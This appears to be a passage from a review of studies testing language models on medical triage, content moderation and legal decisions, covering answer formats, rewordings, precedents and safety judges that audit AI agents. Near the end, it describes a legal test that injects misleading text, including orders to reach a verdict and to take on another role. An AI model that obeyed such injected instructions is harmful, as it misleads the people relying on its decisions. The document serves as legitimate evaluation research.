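The ketone threshold is also uncertain. Umpierrez and colleagues report that a level of 3.0 identifies ketoacidosis with sensitivity and specificity above 90%, but *The effectiveness of blood glucose and blood ketone measurement* traces that figure to preliminary recommendations based on only 14 patients. In that study's data, a bicarbonate level of 18 corresponded to an average ketone level of 4.3. The patient's level is 0.2 below the threshold, which is small compared with the difference between 3.0 and 4.3.

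A patient can need urgent care without meeting the criteria for a diagnosis. Ketoacidosis can develop within hours, so someone just below the threshold in the morning may be above it by the evening. This patient also had an anion gap of 18, another sign of excess acid. The 2024 panel associates values above 12 with ketoacidosis, although it no longer recommends the anion gap as a main criterion. A doctor could reasonably send the patient to hospital as a precaution.

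The patient advice page *Diabetic ketoacidosis*, from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), tells people with a blood ketone level of 1.6 to 3 to call their diabetes team or the NHS helpline now, and those with a level above 3 to go to an emergency department. By that standard, the study's option C is too slow for this patient, and option D is more than the patient needs.

The same advice gives a reason for the two versions of the vignette to have different answers. The NHS sends people to an emergency department if they have symptoms of ketoacidosis and don't know their ketone level. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 16 responses without lab results and in 11 of 16 with them. The study counted the other five as failures because it used the same correct answer for both versions. Under the NHS advice, learning that the level is 2.8 lowers the urgency, so these five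 responses were right to lower it but lowered it too much.

A better reason to fault some of the five is that the recommendation was inconsistent with the system's own diagnosis. In at least one explanation, the system described the results as "early or mild" ketoacidosis and still recommended C, but even mild ketoacidosis calls for hospital care, according to Umpierrez and colleagues.

The emergency label is therefore a defensible precaution, but the criteria that the study cites don't clearly support it. A clearer test would include cases that meet the criteria and cases that don't. On the strict reading, a patient must meet all three conditions, so it would not be enough to raise the ketone level to 3.4, or to lower the pH to 7.27 and the bicarbonate to 16. A model that follows the criteria should diagnose ketoacidosis only when both changes are made. A tester who wants to score urgency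 as well as diagnosis would also need an answer option for calling a care team at once.

### A relative's remark and a normal blood test

A friend's or relative's opinion that the symptoms are nothing serious adds little medical information, so it should rarely change the advice. For the edge cases, Ramaswamy and colleagues counted how often an answer differed from the answer to the plain version of the same vignette. The answer differed in 8 of 240 responses without such an opinion (3.3%) and 32 of 240 with one (13.3%).

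The study did not repeat identical prompts or add a neutral remark, but another of its changes allows a rough comparison. Adding a sentence about difficulty getting care also lengthened the message, but the rates were 9.6% with it and 7.1% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. So the content of the remark probably mattered, not just the extra text.

The consequences were mostly mild. About 96% of edge-case answers stayed within the range that the physicians accepted, so most of the changes were from one acceptable letter to another. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care. If the remark had simply reassured the system, that number would probably have been higher.

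On the more urgent cases with a single correct letter, the remark had no detectable effect on ChatGPT Health. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave other models the original study's prompts for the ketoacidosis patient without lab results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in all 8 conditions without the remark but in only 1 of 8 with it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16. So the reassuring remark can affect more than borderline cases, depending on the model.

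Neither race nor gender had a detectable effect on ChatGPT Health's triage, but the system made too few errors for the study to rule one out. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of under-triage among Black patients ran from about half to 7.5 times the odds among other patients.

The sharpest contrast involved a patient with suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT Health can display a notice with a link to a crisis line below its answer. The notice appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 when the message also included normal lab results. Normal lab results do not make suicide less likely, and the triage advice was the same in both versions.

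The researchers then tested seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each with and without objective data. The notice never appeared in 10 of the 14 versions. In one scenario the earlier pattern reversed, and the notice appeared in all 16 responses with objective data but only 7 of 16 without, so objective data does not always suppress the notice. The notice also did not track the danger, since it never appeared for two of the three patients who had identified a method. The two versions of each scenario differed by many lines of text rather than a single detail, so the study cannot show which detail made the difference.

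### Letters, free text and conditional answers

OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, according to Pulse, a British publication for family doctors. People usually write in their own words, and a chatbot can answer in prose and ask questions. One of the paper's reviewers had made a similar objection. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the four letters because they make scoring reproducible, and argued that the system was unlikely to do better with the less complete messages real patients send.

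Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested how much the format matters. For their first experiment, a physician directed language models in writing 17 new scenarios with similar diagnoses. The team gave these to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and later added GPT-5.3 Instant.

One test presented the same asthma case in two answer formats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 0 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer in free text. GPT-5.2 improved from 4 correct runs with letters to 25 with free text, and Gemini 3 Flash from 6 to 25. Both Claude models were right all 25 times in either format. Across all 17 scenarios, the original five models were right 63.6% of the time with the exam-style prompt and 70.1% of the time with patient-style messages and free-text answers.

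The comparison across all 17 scenarios changed several things at once, and its scenarios were not those of the original study. The team therefore ran a stricter experiment on the 60 vignettes that Ramaswamy and colleagues released. They tested GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 and the same two Claude and two Gemini models. They rewrote each vignette as a patient might phrase it, keeping every fact, and a physician checked the rewrites. Two language-model judges converted the free-text answers into letters. The table shows the results in percent, counting any letter in the accepted range as right.

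| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Right on all 60 vignettes | Under-triage on the 4 emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8 | 16.7 |
| Original | Free text | 80.6 | 35.4 |
| Patient's own style | Letter | 84.4 | 20.8 |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 78.7 | 50.0 |

This time, free text did slightly worse overall and much worse on the emergencies. But in the patient-style messages, every free-text answer counted as under-triage on an emergency was recorded as a C, and the written advice was often more urgent than that. For the ketoacidosis patient without lab results, the typical answer was to check glucose and ketones at once, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. This is a *conditional answer*, which gives the deciding fact and what to do in each case. It is also close to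 the NHS advice. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and disregard the conditions, so they often recorded a C.

By a keyword count, 60% of the free-text answers said that the need for more urgent care depended on information the model did not have, and 37% asked the patient a question. A single letter cannot represent such answers, and a test that stops after one message cannot measure the value of asking a question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend scripting the patient's replies in advance, so that a test can score the final advice the patient gets.

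Their results don't show that the format alone caused the original failures. Because the models wrote a new answer for each format, the team acknowledges that some of the difference may be in the advice rather than the scoring. Format also cannot explain why systems responded differently to the same prompt. When the asthma message included objective data and the answer was a letter, the six newer models recommended the emergency department in all 12 responses. ChatGPT Health did so in only 3 of 16, and it answered C in the one condition that exactly matched the team's.

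Without the objective data, the six models recommended the emergency department for the asthma patient in only 4 of 12 responses. That is reasonable if the low peak flow and high carbon dioxide are what make the case an emergency. A physician who audited a sample of the answers did not agree with the study's label that this patient needed the emergency department. Both scenarios behind the 52% therefore have disputable labels, and clinicians disagree about many close cases like these. The physician rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as clinically safe, but the sample was small and deliberately weighted towards difficult cases.

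The same instructions can also help one model and harm another. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tried a longer prompt that told models to reason like a front-line clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon someone must see the patient. In a single run on the patient-style messages, GPT-5.3 Instant got 90.0% right with this prompt, compared with 86.7% when it only chose a letter. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 66.7%, down from 81.7%. A hospital that changes the instructions or the model would therefore need to test the new combination, even if the instructions and the model had each done well before.

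Related work that the team cites on smaller open models may help explain why the answer format matters. Internal signals for medical concepts were active while those models read a case, whichever format they had to use, but inactive when the models chose a letter. This suggests that a model can represent the medical facts and still fail to use them in a multiple-choice answer, though nobody has shown that the same happens in the larger commercial models.

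### Changing the patient's tone

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how models and physicians respond when a message describes the patient differently. They had GPT-4o rewrite clinical cases in four ways: switching the patient's gender, removing signs of gender, making the tone more emotional or colloquial, and making it more hesitant or anxious. Ten physicians and five models then answered three yes-or-no questions about whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see someone in person, and needed a test or referral. The correct answer was the majority answer of three physicians on the original case. No physician saw more than one version of a case.

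On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. When the tone became more emotional or colloquial, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points.

A rewrite can accidentally change the medical facts, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same. In those cases, the physicians' accuracy rose by an average of 0.8 points, while MedGemma-27B lost 1.3 points, Llama-3.3-70B 3.5, GPT-4o 3.6, Qwen2.5-32B 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B 14.2. DeepSeek's published losses on the three questions average 10.9, not 14.2, although every other overall figure matches the average of its three parts. DeepSeek's loss on the first question may be misprinted as 0.7, because a loss of 10.7 would bring the average to 14.2.

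The contrast between the models and the physicians is partly a result of how the researchers selected cases. They kept only cases on which the physicians' majority verdict was stable, which made a large change in the physicians' accuracy unlikely, but they did not select cases on which the models were stable. The selection is still useful for judging the models, because a model whose accuracy falls 13 points on these cases is reacting to rewrites that did not alter the physicians' majority verdict. However, the study has no paraphrase baseline like the one Yang and colleagues used, so the changes in gender and tone may not have caused the losses.

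All five models are old by now, so the size of the losses is a poor guide to current systems. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the others are open models from 2024 and 2025 with at most 70 billion parameters. The study also found that the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and that rewording tended to make this worse. ChatGPT Health's errors on home-care cases also consisted of recommending more care than necessary.

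### First impressions and later facts

In an emergency department, a nurse asks about the chief complaint, the patient's main reason for coming, then takes a history and measures vital signs. Any of these may determine how urgent the case is. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested whether models use facts that come late. They showed six models increasingly long portions of conversations between nurses and patients, and asked for an urgency level from 1 to 5 at five points, the first after four turns. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5, and two sizes each of the open models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. Language models had generated 425 of the conversations from hospital records, and clinicians had written another 50.

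The researchers measured agreement with the correct levels by *quadratic weighted kappa*:

κ = 1 − Σ(*i* − *j*)²*O*ᵢⱼ / Σ(*i* − *j*)²*E*ᵢⱼ.

Here *O*ᵢⱼ is the share of cases in which the correct level is *i* and the model answers *j*, and *E*ᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. An error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

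When the models received the complete written record at once, they scored between 0.59 and 0.70. They scored lower at every point in the conversations and did not improve significantly as they read further. Deleting the first four turns, which contained the chief complaint, changed the initial scores by 0.02 to 0.21, and the effect persisted. When the researchers moved those turns to the end, the scores recovered once the models reached them. Deleting blocks of later turns made almost no difference.

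To test whether missing information could explain the results, the researchers gave 50 of the generated conversations to three expert clinicians, who could decide at each point whether to answer or read on. The clinicians scored 0.89, 0.93 and 0.94, so the conversations still contained the information needed to judge urgency. Given the same choice, the best model, the larger Gemma, scored 0.30, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.28 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.22. The clinicians also tended to wait longer than the models before answering.

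The models could find important facts in the later turns. On average, Claude and GPT-5.5 agreed on 3.8 warning signs in the most urgent generated cases and 1.8 in the least urgent. But finding the facts did not lead to better answers. For the four open models, the researchers measured the *surprisal* of the correct triage level, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to that level. Average surprisal rose by 0.74 to 1.82 between the first and last measurements. The typical probability of the correct level therefore fell to between about a half and a sixth of its starting value as the models read more (*e*^0.74 ≈ 2.1 and *e*^1.82 ≈ 6.2).

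The main test ran with the models' extended reasoning turned off. Turning it on slightly raised the smaller Gemma's score and lowered the scores of both commercial models. These models are among the more recent in published triage tests, but they too are older than the leading systems of December 2026.

The experiment does not measure how a model responds to any single late fact, because deleting a block of turns removes many facts at once. The overall score can also stay the same while individual answers change in both directions. A more direct test would change one late measurement, such as the patient's oxygen level, from safe to dangerous and count how often the urgency level changes.

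A familiar story may affect a model's answer much as an early chief complaint does. In the altered ethics problems from Mount Sinai, Soffer, Sorin, Nadkarni and Klang changed the fact that created the dilemma, but models often gave the answer that suited the original. Even OpenAI's o1, designed to reason at length before answering, gave answers that reflected the change in only a few cases. The researchers compare this to the fast, intuitive thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described in people. A simpler explanation is that the models had learned the original problems in training.

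A tester could check this explanation by pairing each famous problem with a new one that has the same structure. For the transfusion problem, for example, the new case could involve an unfamiliar treatment and different reasons for refusing it. The parents would refuse in one version and consent in the other. If a model responds to the parents' consent in the new case but not in the famous one, familiarity probably caused the error. If it overlooks their consent in both, it has a more general problem using the deciding fact.

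## Testing content moderation

In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink image about the signs of breast cancer. Five of its eight photographs of symptoms showed uncovered female nipples. Facebook, Instagram's owner, generally banned such pictures but allowed them for breast cancer awareness. Its automated nudity classifier removed the post anyway. The user appealed to the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's (now Meta's) moderation decisions. Facebook restored the post in December, after that October's awareness campaign had ended.

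The Oversight Board's January 2021 decision, *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, found that removing the post had broken Facebook's own rules. The post's purpose was decisive, because the rules would have forbidden the same photographs without a health-related or other permitted purpose. The words "Breast Cancer", in Portuguese at the top left of the image, indicated that purpose, but the automated system failed to recognise them.

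The Board also criticised the rules because Instagram's guidelines made exceptions for mastectomy scars and breastfeeding but did not mention breast cancer awareness, and because users were not told that Facebook's more detailed standards took precedence. Someone who labelled this post using only Instagram's guidelines could have marked the removal as correct.

Meta later improved its detection of text in images and added a classifier for health content. It reported that over four weeks in spring 2023, these changes sent 1,000 more posts to human reviewers instead of removing them. But according to the Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025), Meta wrongly removed 15 more awareness posts from October and November 2024, and restored them only after the Board brought them to its attention. These 15 posts can't be used to calculate an error rate, because they include only cases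 where users appealed to the Board.

A test of this exception also needs the opposite case, such as a pornographic picture with a breast cancer hashtag. A model that looks only for the words "breast cancer" would get the awareness post right and the pornographic one wrong.

### Details that often decide a case

Purpose is one of several details that can reverse a moderation decision. The examples below are invented, and platforms' rules differ.

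| Detail | Probably allowed | Probably forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | A member of a group uses a slur for that group about herself | An outsider calls her the same word |
| Target | "This religion's teachings are disgusting" | "This religion's followers are disgusting" |
| Purpose | A picture of a wound in a first-aid guide | The same picture in a post that celebrates the attack |
| Audience | A crude joke in a forum for adults | The same joke on a children's channel |
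| Quotation or use | "He called me a [slur]. Please report him." | "You are a [slur]." |

Paul Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck, an early test set of such contrasts, in 2021. It matched hateful posts with harmless ones that looked similar, such as posts that quoted hate speech to condemn it. The hate-speech classifiers of the time often flagged the harmless posts too. Those classifiers are now out of date, but HateCheck used the same method as the minimal pairs described earlier.

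The rule can also change while the post stays the same. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested how more than 20 language models judged 2,000 posts under four sets of rules. The rules for shopping reviews forbade all insults, while those for comments on a news livestream forbade hatred of certain groups but allowed ordinary insults. The models often failed to update their answers, especially when a rule permitted something they would normally treat as harmful. Some of these apparent errors may come from the labels, because three language models supplied them and a person stepped in only when all three disagreed.

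### When the deciding fact is missing from the post

A moderator often cannot tell from a post who wrote it or who will see it. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice when such a fact is missing. It breaks public policies from platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 small rules and records 92 relations between them. For example, the exception for breast cancer awareness overrides the ban on nudity.

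Experts then labelled 2,166 posts that combined a picture with text. Of these, 918 were *decidable*, meaning the rules that apply to the post lead to a single outcome, and 1,248 were *underdetermined*, meaning missing context could change the outcome. The missing context was always the audience (general or children) or the purpose (medical, educational, public safety, or none of these).

The researchers scored the models by *macro-F1*, the average F1 across the labels. For each label, F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is how often the model is right when it uses that label, and *R* is the share of posts with that label that it finds. With these numbers of posts, a coin toss would score about 50, and a model that called every post underdetermined would score about 37.

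The table shows this score for seven of the ten models and for two trained human experts, who judged a subset of the posts. The other columns show results after the researchers supplied the missing context by creating versions of each underdetermined post with different audiences or purposes. The last column is the share of posts for which the model got every version right.

| Model | Is context missing? (macro-F1) | Outcome with context (macro-F1) | Every version right (%) |
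|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 64.5 | 63.5 | 33.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 60.1 | 53.7 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.2 | 63.1 | 35.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.6 | 67.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.7 | 64.0 | 30.0 |
| LLaVAGuard-7B | 48.7 | 49.6 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 38.6 | 62.6 | 28.5 |
| Human experts | 88.9 | 91.5 | 84.2 |

GPT-5.4 was only slightly better than chance at recognising missing context, and the best model was a small open one. Experts scored high, which shows that the distinction is clear enough for them to apply. But the researchers removed cases that remained ambiguous after expert review, so the benchmark leaves out some of the most borderline cases.

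Lu, Wang and colleagues offer weak evidence for their suggestion that the strongest models may force a decision when they should hold back. In one analysis, Claude Opus 4.6 was right on only 7.4% of the posts that remained underdetermined whether shown with the text, the picture or both. But it was right on only 8.2% of the posts that were decidable in all three conditions, so its errors were not specific to missing context.

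The models still made mistakes when they were given the context. The best model got every version right for only 35.4% of posts, so the models often failed to change their answer when the audience or purpose required it, or changed it when they should not have. They were also worse at recognising a post's purpose than its visible content. LLaVAGuard-7B, which its developers trained for safety decisions, scored 83.7 on rules about visible content but only 35.9 on rules about purpose. A moderation system that relied on it might detect the nudity in an awareness post but miss the reason for it.

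Giving the models the relevant rule structure didn't help much either. No model's score for recognising missing context rose by more than 5.5 points, and GPT-5.4's fell by 3.8. A model has to notice that a fact is missing before it can ask for it, but when a platform should ask is a separate question.

### Rewording the policy

Rewording a policy without changing its meaning should not change how it is applied. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested this on *safety judges*, language models that read a record of what an AI agent did and decide whether it complied with a written policy. Judging agents' actions is similar to moderating social media posts because both involve applying a written policy to a case.

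The researchers rewrote the policy in three ways that kept its meaning. They rearranged sentences, replaced phrases such as "must not" with "is prohibited from", or moved the exceptions from the middle of the policy to a section at the front. Three people checked that each rewrite preserved the policy's force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default rule and level of risk. For comparison, the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change many verdicts.

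The next table gives the results in percent. The three columns for equivalent rewrites show how many more verdicts changed, or *flipped*, than when the researchers repeated the same question. A negative figure means fewer flipped.

| Judge | Flips on repeating | Sentences rearranged | "Is prohibited from" | Exceptions moved | Strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 61.5 |
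| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | 59.0 |

Replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from" had little effect except on Gemini 3 Flash. Moving the exceptions had a larger effect on most judges. This matters for content moderation because exceptions decide many close cases. No equivalent rewrite affected GPT-5.6-sol, the largest of the five judges.

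In Weng and colleagues' tests, every judge changed at least three times as many verdicts when the policy became lenient as it did after any equivalent rewrite. Almost all of the changes under the lenient policy were from unsafe to safe, as expected. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that the judges react to real and cosmetic changes with comparable strength.

They also divided the flips by whether there was a good reason for them. A flip is *explainable* if the case is ambiguous, meaning that human labels differ between a strict and a lenient standard, or if the rewrite slightly changed the policy, for example from "must not" to "should avoid". A flip is *unreasonable* if the case is clear and the rewrite kept the policy's meaning. Between 53% and 72% of flips were explainable, depending on the judge. The unreasonable share was 18% for GPT-5.4-mini, 29% for Gemini 3 Flash,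 31% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 31% for GPT-5.6-sol and 43% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers classed the small remainder as borderline.

If flips occurred at random, about 30% of them would count as unreasonable, because half the cases in the main sample for this analysis were clear and three of the five kinds of rewrite kept the meaning (0.5 × 0.6). GPT-5.6-sol's share was 31%, and its verdicts flipped no more often after equivalent rewrites than on repetition. Its flips may be ordinary randomness rather than sensitivity to wording, though randomness is still a fault in a judge. DeepSeek's 43% is harder to explain as randomness.

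One of the unreasonable flips involved an agent that had correctly refused a clearly illegal request. The judge rated the refusal unsafe every time under the original policy, but safe after the policy's exceptions were moved to the front, even though they were irrelevant to the case. The second verdict seems right. A flip shows that a judge is inconsistent but not which of its answers is wrong, so a platform that edits its policy for clarity should recheck both consistency and accuracy.

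### Where models disagree about Bluesky posts

Models can apply different parts of a policy even when its wording is fixed. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, collected and hand-labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. The policy they gave the models contained 177 rules, including definitions, principles and exceptions.

In a random sample of 1,000 posts, Gemini 3.5 found 67% of the posts that broke the rules, and 55% of the posts it flagged were real violations. Bluesky's own system found only 12% of the violations but raised no false alarms. These percentages are rough because only about 27 posts in the sample broke the rules. Giving the models detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the share of posts they flagged.

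The researchers looked more closely at how two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, judged 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled as violations. The models usually agreed, but they differed in two main ways. Qwen often classed adult content as pornography where Gemma chose a milder label such as "sexual", and it often allowed posts that Gemma called rude.

The models also cited the policy passages supporting each decision. When they agreed, they tended to cite the same rules, and their rankings of the rules by citation frequency had a correlation of 0.82. When they disagreed, the correlation fell to 0.58. On the posts that only Gemma called rude, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen more often cited the exceptions. This suggests they differed over whether an exception applied, though cited rules, like ChatGPT Health's explanations, are only a clue to the cause.

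Two of the researchers then judged which model had made the better decision and which had better supported its decision from the policy. They could choose either model, both or neither. On posts that one model called rude and the other safe, they agreed on the support 60% of the time but on the decision only 40% of the time. Random choices would agree 25% of the time.

This low agreement is specific to the disputed posts. When two researchers labelled all 4,000 posts, their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 out of a possible 1. A test that gives each disputed post a single correct answer would therefore treat one defensible reading as an error. Some of the disagreement may also arise because the researchers were not professional moderators and judged each post without the conversation around it, which can show whether a rude reply was a joke between friends.

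### Deciding by precedent

If a policy doesn't settle a close case, a moderator can follow the decision in a similar past case. This treats similar users alike even when people disagree about what should be allowed. A system can automate this by storing past decisions and looking up the most similar ones.

*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. A language model first turns each post into a structured summary, which keeps the riskiest phrases word for word and adds the main claim, the topic and the type of expression. A second model converts the summary into a list of numbers so the system can measure how similar two posts are. The system then finds the 16 most similar precedents. Each precedent has its own threshold and counts as a vote for its recorded label only if its similarity to the new post reaches that threshold.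 The system applies the label with the most votes, or sends the post to a person if no precedent reaches its threshold.

When the policy changes, moderators relabel the affected precedents, and nobody needs to retrain a model. The researchers had moderators sort 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women into four levels of risk, and kept 5,000 of the posts for testing. A policy change altered the correct label for 10,000 of the 50,000 posts. The system's average precision, the share of its labels that were right, fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%, while that of a model fine-tuned on labelled posts fell from 77.2% to 65.1%. People must still decide how the new policy applies to each affected precedent.

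A small edit can reverse the right answer, so comparing similar posts helps only if the measure of similarity captures the decisive fact. When the researchers skipped the structured summary and compared the original posts directly, precision and recall were between 65% and 69% on a balanced test of safe and unsafe posts. With the summary, they were between 85% and 88%.

The library also needs precedents on both sides of the line between permitted and forbidden posts. Majumdar and colleagues gave models past Bluesky decisions instead of detailed rules. For the best model, typical examples of each violation worked about as well as the rules but cost almost three times as much. When the examples were instead the violations most similar to the new post, the models did much worse and flagged too many posts, often as rude. This is probably because they saw the most similar forbidden posts but not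 the most similar permitted ones. The safe examples were ordinary posts from a separate collection.

A more serious risk is that a precedent may carry the wrong label. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this with refund requests and insurance claims in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. They chose 65 requests that the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied, then showed it each request with three near-copies. In one set of copies, the details supported approval under the policy, and in the other they supported denial. The researchers also varied the decision recorded on the copies, regardless of the facts. The table shows the percentage of times the model approved the original request.

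| Decision recorded on the three precedents | Precedents' facts support approval | Precedents' facts support denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1 | 73.6 |
| None shown | 33.1 | 59.2 |
| Deny | 5.6 | 28.7 |

Changing the decisions recorded in the precedents from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by an average of 41.7 percentage points. In one case, a customer wanted a refund for a game after an update removed its cooperative mode. The model approved the request in none of six attempts when the precedents were marked "deny" and in all six when the same precedents were marked "approve".

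The facts had the opposite effect. Precedents that deserved approval made the model less likely to approve the new request, perhaps because the request looked weak beside them. The effect was about as large on requests that human annotators would approve as on those they would deny, so it was not simply a correction towards the right answer. Even correctly labelled precedents lowered the approval rate, from 55.1% with no precedents to 44.1% or 28.7%.

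The danger is greatest when a precedent closely resembles the new case. When the precedents were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, changing their labels moved approvals by only 9 points, which could be due to chance. A good search finds near-copies, which are common on social media because people repost the same images. CaseLaw counts precedents' labels as votes instead of showing the precedents to a language model, so the effect of the facts may not arise there, but a wrong label would still count.

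Rechecking the precedents helps, but only to a degree. Yao and colleagues had a model decide each stored case again before using it. When a random quarter of the labels were wrong, using them unchecked moved decisions 18.3 points toward the errors, and rechecking reduced that shift by 12 to 20 points. On the measure the researchers had chosen in advance, however, rechecking removed only 31–50% of the shift, short of their 70% goal. The checking model also made its own mistakes.

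Meta keeps banks of forbidden images and automatically removes copies of them. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes how Meta wrongly added a cartoon about police violence to one of these banks, which led to mass removals of the cartoon. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board. A system that decides by precedent should therefore review a stored decision as soon as an appeal against it succeeds, so that it does not keep repeating an error.

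## Testing legal judgment

Courts are meant to treat like cases alike, so a lawyer who argues that an earlier decision does not govern a new case has to point to a difference that matters in law, such as what the defendant knew. An AI system that helps to decide cases has to meet the same standard. It fails if it convicts a courier whether or not he knew what was in the parcel, or if it convicts a poor courier and acquits a rich one on the same evidence.

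### A rule and a balancing test

The courier's offence is a rule, so he is guilty only if every condition is met.

In a balancing test, strength on one factor can make up for weakness on another. Suppose a newspaper prints a photograph of a government minister leaving a clinic, and a court must weigh press freedom against the minister's privacy. Two factors favour the newspaper: the illness may affect the minister's work (weight 3), and the photographer stood in a public street (weight 2). The intrusion into the minister's medical affairs counts against the newspaper, with a weight of 4.5 for a serious illness and 1 for a cold.

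| Illness | Photographer in a public street? | For the newspaper | Against | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | Yes | 5 | 4.5 | Newspaper, by 0.5 |
| Serious | No | 3 | 4.5 | Minister, by 1.5 |
| Cold | Yes | 5 | 1 | Newspaper, by 4 |
| Cold | No | 3 | 1 | Newspaper, by 2 |

The photographer's position changes the result when the illness is serious but not when it is a cold. In general, removing a factor from the winning side reverses the result if the factor weighs more than that side's margin.

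The example leaves out a lot. Judges seldom assign fixed weights, and two judges may weigh the same factor differently. A judge who put the intrusion at 5.5 would rule for the minister in the first row. Factors also interact. A cold would hardly affect the minister's work, so the first factor should shrink along with the intrusion. A photographer who took the picture through the clinic window would lose the advantage of the public street and also make the intrusion worse. A tester therefore can't calculate the right answer to a balancing test the way software can for the helpline's rule.

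### Editing criminal cases

Most tests of legal AI use statutes, which list their conditions. Chen and colleagues found that legal models make both kinds of error. They sorted possible edits by the part of a legal argument that each edit affects.

| Should the answer change? | What the edit affects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Elements of the offence | What the defendant did, the amount, the harm, the cause |
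| Yes | State of mind | Intent or negligence, knowledge or ignorance |
| Yes | Exceptions and conditions | Self-defence, an unfinished attempt, surrender to the police |
| Yes | The line between similar offences | Theft or fraud, robbery or extortion |
| No | People and procedure | Gender, ethnicity, wealth, publicity around the trial |
| No | Wording | Paraphrases, facts in a different order |
| No | The law cited | A similar statute that does not apply, an invented authority |
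| No | Pressure on the conclusion | Emotional language, an order to reach a certain verdict |

In their experiments, a model reads a case and lists the articles of Chinese criminal law that apply. The should-change test draws on 8,000 pairs of short cases. Some pairs differ in more than one fact. In one bribery case, the edit adds a middleman, a benefit and a surrender to the police, although only the surrender brings in a new article. For the stability test, the researchers appended misleading text to longer cases from real judgments. The text contained a citation of a made-up authority, a demand for a verdict, an instruction to take on another role, or an imitation of the answer format.

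They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 alone and as part of LexGuard, a system that they designed. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 alone | With LexGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Change score after should-change edits | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Exactly the right articles after should-change edits | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Same articles before and after misleading text | 0.06 | 0.26 |

The paper's main text and appendix describe the change score in the first row differently. The main text defines it as the share of should-change edits after which the model's answer differs in any way from its first answer. A model that swaps one wrong list of articles for another therefore gets full credit, so erratic behaviour would look like legal sensitivity. The appendix describes a better measure, which compares the model's answer with the articles that apply after the edit. The second row doesn't have this ambiguity because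 it counts only lists that are exactly right.

The stability score is strict, because the longer cases involve about five articles each and a model that adds or drops one of them counts as having changed its answer. Even so, keeping the same list in only 6% of cases is poor. The size of LexGuard's improvement is less certain, because the paper's figures conflict. The paper reports that LexGuard was right both before and after the misleading text was added in 16% of cases overall. But when the results are broken down by dataset and type of text, LexGuard was right before the text was added in at most 11.4% of cases in any group.

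LexGuard did much better than GPT-5.2 on its own at telling similar offences apart. When at least one of a group of easily confused articles applied, LexGuard picked exactly the right ones 89% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's usual mistake was leaving out an article that applied, rather than choosing a similar one that didn't.

### How LexGuard checks facts against a statute

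LexGuard separates finding the facts from applying the law. Language models first translate each statute into logical conditions, and the system checks these for contradictions and tests them on known cases. One AI agent then reads the new case as a prosecutor and another as a defence lawyer. Each lists the facts, with the passages that support them, and proposes articles that might apply. Finally, a *solver*, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, tests each proposed article against the facts.

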